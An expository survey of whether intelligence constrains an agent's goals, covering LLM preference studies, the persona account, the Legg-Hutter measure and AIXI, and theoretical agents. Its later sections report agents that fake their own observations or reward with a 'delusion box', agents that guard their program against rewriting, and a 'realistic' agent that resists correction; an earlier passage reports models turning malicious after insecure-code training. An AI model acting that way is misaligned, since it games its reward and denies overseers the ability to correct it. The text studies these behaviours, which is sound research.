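The British philosopher Nick Land argued in a 2013 blog post, *Against Orthogonality*, that a mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete one that uses it for anything else. On this view, a paperclip maximizer is at a disadvantage because it keeps diverting effort from improving itself to making paperclips, and in the long run the minds that matter will be those that pursue intelligence for its own sake.

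Suppose two machines start with equal abilities. The first puts all its effort into self-improvement and grows 10% a year, while the second spends part of its effort on paperclips and grows 8%. After a century, the first will be about 13,800 times as capable as it was at the start, and the second about 2,200 times. The first will be more than six times as capable as the second and might be able to take its resources.

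But if the second machine cared about the total number of paperclips ever made, it could spend the century improving itself, grow as fast as its rival and make the paperclips afterwards. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many patient agents would do this. So competition favours minds that act for a while as though intelligence were their goal, but it may give no extra advantage to minds that want nothing else. If one machine got so far ahead that it had no rivals, competition would no longer restrict its goals.

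Land also pointed out that in nature, the things creatures want for their own sake began as means to something else. For example, sweet food helped our ancestors survive, and now people want it for the taste. This explains well where final goals come from, but the same process produced a love of music and a fear of spiders. It seems to turn means into many different ends, not all of which lead to greater intelligence.

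His argument is about which minds would last, so it doesn't conflict with Bostrom's claim that other minds are possible. He also assumes that a mind pursuing intelligence for its own sake would know what counted as more intelligence.

### Measuring what language models prefer

Existing AI systems can't easily settle whether a particular kind of mind is possible. One superintelligence whose goal was to count grains of sand would show that such a mind is possible, but finding many machines with humanlike goals wouldn't rule it out. Studies of current models can show which goals today's methods tend to produce, but researchers first have to establish that the models have stable preferences at all.

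In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly showed 23 language models two possible outcomes from a list of 500 and made them choose the one they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

They then tried to describe all of a model's choices with a single set of values, called utilities. Each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², which allows for some inconsistency. The predicted probability that the model will prefer *x* to *y* is:

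Φ((*μx* − *μy*) ÷ √(*σx*² + *σy*²))

Φ is the standard bell-curve function, which turns any number into a probability. If the averages are equal, the prediction is 50%. If they differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the prediction is about 84%.

This description fitted larger models better. Their choices also contained fewer cycles, in which a model chooses a parrot over a kayak, a kayak over a bicycle and a bicycle over a parrot. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

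Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They suspect that the cause is the large amount of training data the models share. The experiment does not separate the effect of intelligence from the effect of similar data, so it doesn't show that intelligence leads to particular goals. A better test would compare equally capable models trained on very different material. Some of the values would also be odd results of greater intelligence. For example, the choices of the OpenAI model GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

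In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would. The model's political bias fell, even on questions that were not in the training data. If a model's preferences can be changed this way while it remains just as capable, that is more direct evidence for the orthogonality thesis than the similarity between models is against it.

### Testing whether the preferences hold up

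Forcing a model to choose can make its preferences look firmer than they are. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and allowed them to answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When asked to state their preferences, individual models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

The task a model is doing also affects its choices. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, some with no surrounding task and others while the models were writing something such as a news article or a Reddit post. The broad order of the utilities stayed much the same, but the rates at which models would trade one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A change of that size would turn ten lives for one into 25 for one, or four for one. The American and Japanese figure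 may therefore be a poor guide to what GPT-4o would choose in the middle of a real task.

Among the models asked to compare countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed most between tasks and a small Llama model changed least. This can be true even if capable models are more consistent within a single task, just as a man may be consistently strict at work and consistently lenient at home.

A preference might also not affect how hard a model works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first worked out the utilities of seven models, which predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. They then asked the models to write pieces such as essays and grant proposals for an imaginary competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Other language models judged the work without seeing the promise.

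| Difference between the two sets of instructions | How often judges preferred the work from the first |
|---|---|
| Promise of a preferred outcome, or of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Urging to do well, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Promise of a harmful outcome, or no promise | 40.5% |

The first result could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%. The other results show that the models could write better or worse, and that the judges could tell the difference. The last result also suggests that the models didn't simply ignore what the sponsor would fund. So a ranking can be very consistent and still not work as a motive, at least for tasks like these.

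Choosing what to do may differ from working harder for a reward. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models were more likely to pick the short version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They preferred explaining concepts to giving relationship advice, and avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. As in the earlier study, more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

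Wang and colleagues suggest that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. For example, developers often reward models for doing tedious work, but the models' favourite questions were ones the researchers had designed to produce the kind of text the models write when they can write anything. That may be a preference for leisure, as Wang and colleagues call it, or the models may choose whatever leads to the text they are most likely to produce anyway. Either way, the preferences don't look like moral truths that a clever mind would be bound to discover. Real estate tasks came last among the types of work tested, and it is hard to see what truth about value would make a model avoid them.

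### Goals learned from human characters

Language models might resemble people in what they want because they learned to imitate people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). To predict text well, a model has to predict what characters will do, so it learns to simulate many kinds of people and fictional robots. Further training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly talk to that character. On this account, the Assistant has humanlike goals because, much like a character in a novel, it is based on people.

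Some of the best evidence comes from training with surprising effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it began to say in unrelated conversations that it wanted to harm people. This didn't happen when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same in both cases, but someone who secretly sabotages a program is probably malicious, while someone who writes bad code on request is only being helpful. The model seems to have learned what sort of character would behave in each way.

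Even an inhuman goal can come from human writing. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with half a sentence about hiding a secret goal, and the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. Its training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but the paperclip maximizer is a famous example in writing about AI.

The rival view is that the underlying system has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant. People call this system a shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and picture the Assistant as its mask. Marks and colleagues contrast this with the view that the model is more like an operating system, which runs the character but wants nothing itself. An intermediate possibility is that the model has a simple mechanism for switching characters. If developers rewarded the model for keeping users engaged, it might switch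 characters whenever a user seemed bored, even though none of the characters cared about engagement.

One of their tests shows how hard it is to decide between these views. They wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and have the model work out a probability with dice if it lands heads, or plan how to poison a city's water if it lands tails. They stopped the message just before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it generally favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while the same model before its later training gave each result about 50%.

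The words were the user's, so the Assistant's preferences seem to show up outside its own speech. A shoggoth might share the Assistant's tastes, or the Assistant's traits might have carried over into everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think their evidence settles the question, and they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains.

The persona account is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom thought that a brain emulation might keep some of the original person's goals even if it became superintelligent. Language models may inherit goals more loosely, from human writing. If so, their goals are humanlike because of their origin, and an equally intelligent machine with a different origin could want something else.

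Marks and colleagues point out that humanlike aims aren't inevitable. A program like AlphaZero never learned from people, so any aims it has can't come from a human character. They think language models might also become less humanlike if developers greatly increased the later stages of training or trained them for work that no human character does, such as running hundreds of factories through industrial sensors. Developers did greatly increase this later training in 2025, but Marks and colleagues had no impression that predictions of models' behavior from the persona account were getting worse.

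## Whether intelligence has a maximum that every mind would accept

A mind that pursued intelligence for its own sake, as Nick Land imagined, would need some way to tell whether it was succeeding. If every mind had to accept the same measure, and that measure had a top score, even minds with very different goals could agree on what the most intelligent mind would be like. The best-known candidate is the formula that Legg and Hutter built from their definition of intelligence, which has a top score that Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI reaches. However, using the formula requires choosing a reference computer, and that choice can change which agents come near the top.

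### Building the formula

Legg and Hutter measure success by reward, a number that the environment sends the agent. A tester can't explain a goal to a rat or to most machines, but can reward them for pursuing it. An agent that cared about something other than reward might get everything it wanted and still score badly.

When agents are scored by adding up their rewards, which one does better can depend on how much we care about the distant future. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 in every round. Another spends 80 rounds exploring, with an average of only 0.2, and then gets 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36, but after 1,000 rounds the quick agent has about 900 and the explorer has 936. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing one level of patience for every environment by allowing only environments in which the total reward is at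 most 1. Each environment then determines how much early success counts in it.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence includes every environment that a computer program could simulate, along with those that involve chance, as long as a program could calculate the odds. The no-free-lunch theorem gives every problem equal weight, but these environments can't all have equal weight because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, based on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same first four terms, and its fifth is 58. People who answer 10 are choosing the simpler rule, perhaps without noticing.

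The simplicity of an environment depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Program lengths depend on the computer that runs the programs, so Legg and Hutter have to pick a universal computer as the reference machine.

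The formula for the intelligence of a policy *π* is then:

Υ(*π*) = sum, over all environments *μ*, of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

*V*(*π*, *μ*) is the policy's expected total reward in environment *μ*, and *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The weights sum to at most 1, as do the rewards in each environment, so every score is between 0 and 1.

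The ranking is sensible for simple agents. Deep Blue can earn rewards only at chess, which has a fairly long description. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, even perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000) to the score. A crude program that remembers which action has earned the most reward after each observation would score much higher, because it can exploit regularities in many simple environments. Looking ahead also raises the score. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at a playground slide can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for none. Sliding down then gives sixteen times the reward that resting would have given in that round, but an agent that considers only the next reward won't deliberately climb.

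Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would score on their formula. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, and Legg and Hutter suggest that some learning programs might not score much lower. So the formula doesn't require humans to be near the top, or even far above today's machines.

### AIXI, the agent with the top score

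AIXI chooses its actions like this:

1. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each one the weight 2^(−*K*(*μ*)).
2. After each observation, it raises the weights of the hypotheses that predicted it well and lowers the others.
3. It considers every possible course of action and calculates the reward to expect from each, averaged over the hypotheses by weight.
4. It takes the first action of the best course, observes what happens and repeats the process.

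In the game with two coins, AIXI would probably start by considering it fairly likely that the coins are fair, since that hypothesis has a short description. If the coins kept landing heads, it would give more weight to hypotheses in which they were bent, and start guessing two heads. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because its calculation includes the benefit of anything useful it might learn by trying an unfamiliar action.

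The calculation in step 3 maximizes what the formula measures, so AIXI has the top score by construction. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, that this means no agent gets a higher average reward when simplicity determines the weights, not that AIXI gets the most reward in every environment. A specialised program could beat AIXI on a particular set of tests. They also point out that AIXI is a way of learning, so the fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training method, not with a trained model.

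AIXI's list of hypotheses leaves out environments that contain another AIXI, because no program can compute what AIXI does and so no program can describe such an environment. Its top score therefore doesn't measure how well it would cope with an equally ideal rival, and it can't represent itself as part of the world. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gets around part of this problem by constructing a larger class of environments that includes agents like the one doing the reasoning. A mind that expected to meet its equals might well prefer an ideal defined over that larger class.

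### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Suppose a reference machine has built-in commands for moving around a grid. On this machine, a certain maze takes 3 bits to describe, and a certain counting game, which needs arithmetic, takes 5. Another machine has built-in arithmetic but no grid commands, so the maze takes 5 bits and the counting game 3. Real descriptions would be much longer, but the sums work the same way. Suppose also that one policy gets a reward of 1 in the maze and nothing elsewhere, and another gets 1 in the counting game and nothing elsewhere.

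| Policy | Score on the grid machine | Score on the arithmetic machine |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the maze | 2^(−3) = 0.125 | 2^(−5) ≈ 0.031 |
| Wins the counting game | 2^(−5) ≈ 0.031 | 2^(−3) = 0.125 |

The maze-solver is four times as intelligent as the counter on the grid machine, and the reverse is true on the arithmetic machine. Both machines work correctly, and each can run every program the other can.

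If an interpreter of *q* bits lets one machine run another's programs, then no environment's shortest description is more than *q* bits longer on the first machine than on the second. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore nearly independent of the machine when descriptions are very long. But the formula uses lengths as exponents, so a difference of *q* bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^*q*. Even a tiny interpreter of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen letters of ordinary text, allows a difference of 2^100, or more than 10^30.

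Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines were simple, and found that the order of their simple examples changed little under natural choices of machine. At the time, nobody had shown how bad the effect of an unlucky choice could be.

### An agent that never leaves a bad policy

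In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), the computer scientist Jan Leike and Hutter himself looked for reference machines that would make AIXI behave badly. Changing the reference machine changes AIXI's prior, the weights it gives to environments before it has observed anything.

The main example is a "dogmatic" prior. It can be built for any policy that a computer could follow, such as one that guesses a sequence of 0s and 1s and is right only every third time. The prior includes an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of hypotheses as long as AIXI follows this policy. If AIXI ever departs from the policy, the reward drops to zero permanently.

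Suppose the prior gives the threatening environment about 99% of the weight and the usual mixture about 1%. AIXI expects the bad policy to earn about a third of the maximum reward. It expects any other policy to earn at most about 1% of the maximum, because the threatening environment would then give it no reward. So it keeps guessing badly, though it could be right half the time by tossing a coin.

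AIXI reasons perfectly from these weights, but it doesn't discover its mistake because the threat doesn't affect what it sees while it obeys. The threatening environment predicts every observation exactly as well as the usual mixture does, so that environment's weight stays at 99% however long AIXI lives. AIXI may disobey only if the reward it expects from the policy falls so low that it has almost nothing to lose by disobeying.

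The problem arises partly because AIXI takes future rewards into account. A version that maximized only its next reward would predict the sequence well, because later punishment wouldn't affect its choices.

Leike and Hutter use the dogmatic prior and related constructions to prove several results about the measure:

- For any reference machine, there is an AIXI built on a different machine that scores almost as low as possible. The proof starts with a terrible policy and makes AIXI cling to it.
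- For any AIXI, there is a measure on which it scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. The measure gives most of its weight to an environment that punishes AIXI's first action forever and rewards any other first action forever.
- Any policy a computer can follow comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some measure. This is true even of doing nothing. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do nothing, and AIXI has the top score on the measure that uses its own prior, so a rock would score nearly as high.
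- If agents have a fixed lifetime, there is a machine on which all policies get the same score. Its programs scramble the agent's actions so thoroughly that pressing one button is as good as pressing any other.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that scores on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence are highly subjective, and that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a reference machine. This doesn't undermine Legg and Hutter's verbal definition, since an agent that does well in a wide range of environments still seems intelligent. The problem is how to turn "a wide range" into one set of weights.

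Looking for an agent that no other agent beats outright doesn't remove the need for weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI meets this standard on any reference machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets it when all computable environments count. For example, a chess champion does worse than someone who always resigns on the first move in a computable environment that gives endless reward for resigning at once and nothing otherwise. She therefore doesn't beat the quitter in every environment.

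The same construction works for any two policies that ever behave differently. One mind can therefore be at least as good as another at everything only if "everything" excludes environments like that one. Most people would exclude them without thinking about it, but in doing so they choose a range of tasks, as François Chollet said they must.

### Why prediction is safer than action

Researchers who study prediction worry much less about the reference machine. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised an ideal predictor that, like AIXI, weights hypotheses by simplicity, but it forecasts a sequence without acting. If a program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. Changing the reference machine changes that length by at most a constant, so it allows only a limited number of extra mistakes.

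*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the same protection in terms of probabilities. For any two universal machines *U* and *V*, there are positive constants *c* and *C* such that, for every sequence *x*:

*c* × (probability of *x* using *U*) ≤ (probability of *x* using *V*) ≤ *C* × (probability of *x* using *U*)

Researchers in this field therefore usually treat the choice of machine as unimportant and prove theorems that hold for all universal machines.

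Acting is different because an agent's choices affect what it gets to see. A weather forecaster who expects sun still finds out if it rains. But a man convinced that a café would poison him never eats there, so he never finds out that the food is good. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI similarly learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not generally those of the actions it avoids. A bad prior can thus lead to a limited number of mistakes in prediction but an unlimited number in action.

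The protection for predictors is also less useful over a short life. If the machine has no programs shorter than a million bits, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a predictor will make fewer than a million mistakes. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, notes that a bad enough machine can make the limit on errors as large as we like.

Young proves that averaging over all universal machines doesn't remove the choice, because any such average gives the same predictions as some single universal machine, and someone still has to decide how much weight each machine gets. Data can reduce the effect of the choice. Young shows that when a predictor learns from a whole collection of sequences, much as a language model is trained on many documents, its average excess error shrinks towards zero as the collection grows. But this result is about prediction, and it doesn't help an agent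 that never visits the café.

### Whether the bad machines are contrived

An obvious objection is that nobody would use these machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. The machine that makes all policies equal, for example, has only programs longer than the agent's lifetime. If we could define what makes a machine natural, we might be able to exclude the unnatural ones and perhaps find that the rest rank agents in much the same way.

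One possible test of whether a machine is natural is whether it and an ordinary machine can run each other's programs with only a short interpreter. The dogmatic machine does surprisingly well on this test. If AIXI would abandon a given policy only when it expected less than 1% of the maximum reward, the dogmatic machine needs about 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. For the ordinary machine to run the dogmatic machine's programs, the interpreter has to include a description of the ordinary machine and of the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" is easy to describe. Leike and Hutter object more generally that this test already assumes an ordinary machine to compare the others with.

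Markus Müller tried to avoid that assumption in work published in 2010. As Leike and Hutter describe it, he tried to derive the machines' weights from how they relate to one another. He considered a random process that moves from machine to machine and is more likely to make moves that need only a short interpreter. If the process spent a stable share of the time at each machine, those shares could serve as weights that nobody had picked. Müller proved that no such stable shares exist.

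More recent proposals look for some other property that a good machine should have. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) compares this to asking which features, apart from matters of taste, make one programming language better than another. It suggests symmetry between reward and punishment. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021), this symmetry means that an agent's score changes sign if we reverse its attitude to reward.

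This would give the scale a natural midpoint, but it seems unlikely to settle the ranking. We could pair the maze with one that punished whatever the original rewarded, and do the same for the counting game. Even if the two programs in each pair were the same length, we still wouldn't know whether the mazes or the counting games should have the shorter programs.

Another response is to accept this dependence and use it. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* suggests that different machines may capture different kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, for example, we could choose a machine on which chess is very easy to program. This fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view that no single way of combining abilities is correct. It also means giving up on a single maximum, since each machine has its own AIXI.

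Genewein and colleagues grant that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest that developers could address this by collecting as much data as possible from "interesting sources" and training a general predictor or agent on it. They also mention restricting the measure to tasks of present or future human interest. The first plan is reasonable for people who want useful machines, but people decide which sources are interesting. Either approach would bring back a human standard, which the original formula was meant to avoid.

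A mind could object to the weights more fundamentally by asking why simplicity should matter at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to measure decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter's examples from intelligence tests show that people regard the simplest continuation as the clever one, but not that a non-human mind must agree. Still, any mind that had to learn from limited evidence would need some way to choose between continuations that fit it equally well, such as 10 and 58 after 2, 4, 6, 8.

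Some preference for simplicity is hard to avoid. There are infinitely many environments, and their weights must add up to a finite number. Since only a finite number of programs have any given length, the weights must shrink towards zero as the shortest descriptions get longer. This is true on every reference machine, so any mind that used weights of this kind would have to ignore nearly all of the very complicated environments. It could still choose which of two fairly simple environments counted more, and a choice of that kind reversed the ranking of the maze-solver and the counter.

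### Success in the long run

An agent can also be optimal in a way that doesn't depend on the reference machine. We can judge it by whether it eventually does well in whichever environment it is in, rather than by its average performance over all environments. The strictest version requires its choices to become and remain as good as the best possible ones in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter report that no agent can achieve this. A weaker version, weak asymptotic optimality, allows occasional lapses as long as the average gap between the agent's prospects and the best available prospects shrinks to zero.

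AIXI fails even the weaker test because it may stop exploring too soon. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp passes on any reference machine because it adds periods of deliberate exploration.

To be sure of finding the best policy in every environment, BayesExp has to take actions, such as drinking bleach, that it predicts will very probably be extremely harmful or dangerous. People tend to regard that as foolish, however much someone might learn from it. A cautious mind could refuse to call BayesExp more intelligent than an agent that left some of those actions untried, and nothing in the mathematics would prove that mind wrong.

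Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could also meet the standard by walking into a trap. If it falls into a pit where every action earns nothing, all its choices are equally good, so it acts optimally from then on, even though it would have been much better off outside.

Thompson sampling is a gentler method of exploring. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, giving one it considers 5% likely a 5% chance of being picked. It acts for a while as though that hypothesis were true, then picks again. Leike proves that the agent's prospects approach those of the best policy in the long run. In environments where agents can recover from their mistakes, its average loss per round also shrinks to zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding Thompson sampling or something like it to AIXI to reduce the harm from a bad prior.

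The condition about recovery matters because an agent can't learn from a mistake that kills it. The guarantees also concern only the long run, so an agent that wasted its first billion years and acted perfectly ever after would meet the standard. Minds that agreed on this standard could still disagree about nearly everything an agent should do within any lifetime we can imagine.

### Limits that apply to every mind

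Some limits hold whatever a mind counts as intelligent. No computer can run AIXI in full, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. For some problems that no program can solve outright, a program can still revise its guesses until it settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike shows that no program can find AIXI's actions even in this way, though a program can use this method to find actions that are almost as good.

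Leike and Hutter prove that computable policies can come as close as we like to AIXI's score, since a big enough table could list AIXI's first billion actions. But no computable policy reaches it, apart from special cases such as a reference machine on which all policies score the same. Outside those cases, for every computable agent there is another that scores slightly higher, so computable agents have no maximum. A limit on size would create one, because a device with a fixed memory can run only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them must do best. Which one does best would still depend on the reference machine.

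Logic also limits what any computer can work out. Rice's theorem is one example. A related result, that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop, has a short proof. Suppose such a checker existed. We could then write a program that ran the checker on its own code and did the opposite of what the checker predicted, running forever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stopping if the prediction was that it would run forever. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the checker cannot exist. Genewein and colleagues also list problems that a computer could solve only with an impractical amount of work. They add that these results often concern the worst cases, and that approximate answers are often good enough.

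Physics limits how fast a given amount of matter can compute. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. This figure is four times the energy contained in a kilogram, about 9 × 10^16 joules, divided by Planck's constant. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations per second weighs far more than a kilogram and is slower than this limit by a factor of more than 10^32.

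Even a device running at Lloyd's limit wouldn't allow a mind to succeed by brute force. If testing a program took only one operation, the device would need about 94 years to test all of the roughly 1.6 × 10^60 possible 200-bit programs, and about 96,000 years for 210-bit programs. Genewein and colleagues note that simple approximations of AIXI would need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for steady gains in intelligence. A cleverer method might do better than a faster device, and the number of operations per second doesn't measure how cleverly a mind uses them.

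Making a mind larger also slows communication between its parts, because no signal travels faster than light. A mind as wide as the Earth would need at least 0.04 seconds to send a message across itself. That is quick by human standards, but each part might do a great deal of thinking in that time. A mind that valued unity might prefer to stay small, while one that valued memory might accept the delay to store more.

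Other limits come from having to act in the physical world. An experiment on how trees grow takes years if no simulation is accurate enough, and building things takes time and energy however good the plans are. Instruments also have limited precision, so a mind may not be able to predict or control a system it fully understands in theory. Genewein and colleagues caution that we can't tell from a list of such limits whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as cure ageing.

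The top score also affects whether intelligence could grow without limit, a question Hutter considered in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). Genewein and colleagues describe one scenario from that work, in which digital minds live in a virtual world that they keep improving. They need the physical world only for more computing power, which lets them support more minds and richer simulations. As their thinking speeds up, they may notice no change in themselves, but the physical world would seem to them to have slowed almost to a halt.

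Such a speed-up doesn't increase intelligence under the Legg-Hutter formula, which counts rounds of action and observation but not the time the agent spends thinking between them. A mind that ran a million times faster but made the same choices would get the same score. Its score also couldn't grow without limit, since no score exceeds 1. Even if the mind learned to master thousands of complicated games, its score might hardly change, because each game would have a tiny weight. It might reasonably decide that the formula was missing something.

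## How an agent's measure of success shapes what it pursues

A mind that rejected the Legg-Hutter formula would still need some measure of success to act on, and its choice could change its whole way of life. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), explored this with four imaginary agents modelled on AIXI. All four learn about their environment in the same way and choose the action with the highest expected score. They differ only in what earns a score and in how they weigh early scores against late ones:

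- The reward agent's score is the reward that arrives with each observation, a number from 0 to 1. It adds up the rewards over a fixed stretch of the future.
- The goal agent scores once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal. Each step of delay halves the value of getting there.
- The prediction agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation.
- The knowledge agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can by some later time.

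Each agent then discovers a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses. The box initially passes every observation on unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace any observation with another.

### What each agent does with the box

The reward agent programs the box to report a reward of 1 forever. It doesn't even have to be certain that the box exists. Suppose it gives the box a probability of *p* and expects an average reward of *r* if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step, and not using it is worth at most *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*). So the agent will start using the box, at the latest, when:

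*p* > 1 ÷ (2 − *r*)

If its average reward is 0.5, it will do so by the time it is about 67% sure. If its average reward is 0.9, it may wait until it is about 91% sure.

The Legg-Hutter formula takes no account of how an agent gets its reward, so it would count an agent that gives itself reward as a success. In an environment with a box that lets agents do this, an agent that uses the box scores higher than one that gets its reward by doing the task.

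The goal agent also cheats if cheating is quicker. Suppose a robot wants to see the view from a mountain top. The climb takes ten steps, but three false observations from the box would satisfy the robot's definition of success. The climb is worth 2^(−10) and the box is worth at least *p* × 2^(−3), where *p* is the probability that the box works. The robot will therefore stay in the valley and look at a fake view if *p* is above 2^(−7), which is less than 1%.

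The prediction agent sets the box to produce something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros, and is never wrong again.

Only the knowledge agent has no lasting use for the box. It wrote the box's program, so it can't learn anything about the outside world from the output. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows which environment it is in. They expect similar behavior from a version that has to learn which environment it is in.

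The four agents reason equally well but end up behaving very differently. The knowledge agent keeps investigating the world. The reward agent could still observe the world, since it has to change only one number in its observations. The goal and prediction agents have to replace their observations entirely, which leaves them blind to the world. Ring and Orseau compare altering observations to drug use, and think the two blind agents resemble human users more closely than the reward agent does.

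*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that these arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. It also objects that the knowledge agent's measure is very specialised, so the example is little help to designers who want an agent to do something other than learn.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, because it behaves as its designers intended. But its measure of success rewards any observation the agent can't predict, whether or not the observation matters. A warehouse full of printed random digits might therefore keep the agent as busy as a library would, even though most people would consider the time in the warehouse wasted.

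### When others can rewrite the agent

Nothing can harm these agents. Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and rewrite each agent's program, and add a fifth agent whose only goal is survival. It scores 1 whenever its program is still the original one.

Once the reward agent has set up the box, the only remaining threat to its reward is a change to its program. In the simplest case, the only alternative program is a simpleton that always does the same thing and sets the reward to 0. The reward agent then gets full reward exactly when its program is intact, which is also when the survival agent scores, so the two agents have the same best plan. This is a strong form of instrumental convergence, since the reward agent now does almost nothing except keep its program intact.

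The goal and prediction agents face a harder problem, because to stay safe they have to watch for danger, and that means letting in real observations. The goal agent might first make itself safe, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. The prediction agent must choose between shutting out real observations, which may get it killed, and letting them in, which helps it live longer but causes it to make more mistakes.

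The knowledge agent also protects its program, because a simpleton learns nothing, and the risk of death makes it a bit more timid. But survival alone doesn't achieve its goal. The survival agent, by contrast, may stop exploring for good. If an action once briefly wiped its program, it might never try that action again, and so never learn that the danger had passed.

### Whether an agent would change its own measure

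None of these agents changes what it counts as success, even though an agent with an easier measure would succeed more often. The usual argument against changing, which Omohundro made in 2008, is that an agent would judge the change by the measure it has now. Suppose someone offers an animal lover a pill that would make her enjoy hunting. She can foresee that she would enjoy shooting deer after taking it, but she refuses because she cares about deer now.

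Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, stated this argument mathematically and found when it fails. In their model, one part of each action affects the world and the other selects the agent's utility function for the next step. A utility function here is a rule that scores each history from 0 to 1.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it calculates the value of its future, and Everitt and colleagues distinguish three ways:

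| Agent | Which utility function judges the future | Whose choices it expects | Attitude to changing itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Either its present or its changed self's | Favourable | Comes to care only about survival |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present self's | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | Its present one | Its changed self's | Unfavourable | Resists correction |

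Suppose a score is worth 10% less for each step the agent waits for it. A steady score of *s* per step is then worth *s* + 0.9*s* + 0.81*s* and so on, which adds up to 10*s*. The agent now averages 0.6, so continuing to play is worth 6. If it used the bug, it would stop trying to play well and would average perhaps 0.1 by its original measure.

The hedonistic agent values the change at 10, because its future self will give everything full marks, so it types the command. The realistic agent values the change at 1, because it foresees that it would play chess carelessly and dislikes that, so it doesn't type the command. The ignorant agent assumes that it will go on playing as before, so it values both options at 6 and might type the command or not. Such an agent could also drive a Mars rover into a rock and wreck its own computer, because it plans as if it will keep thinking normally.

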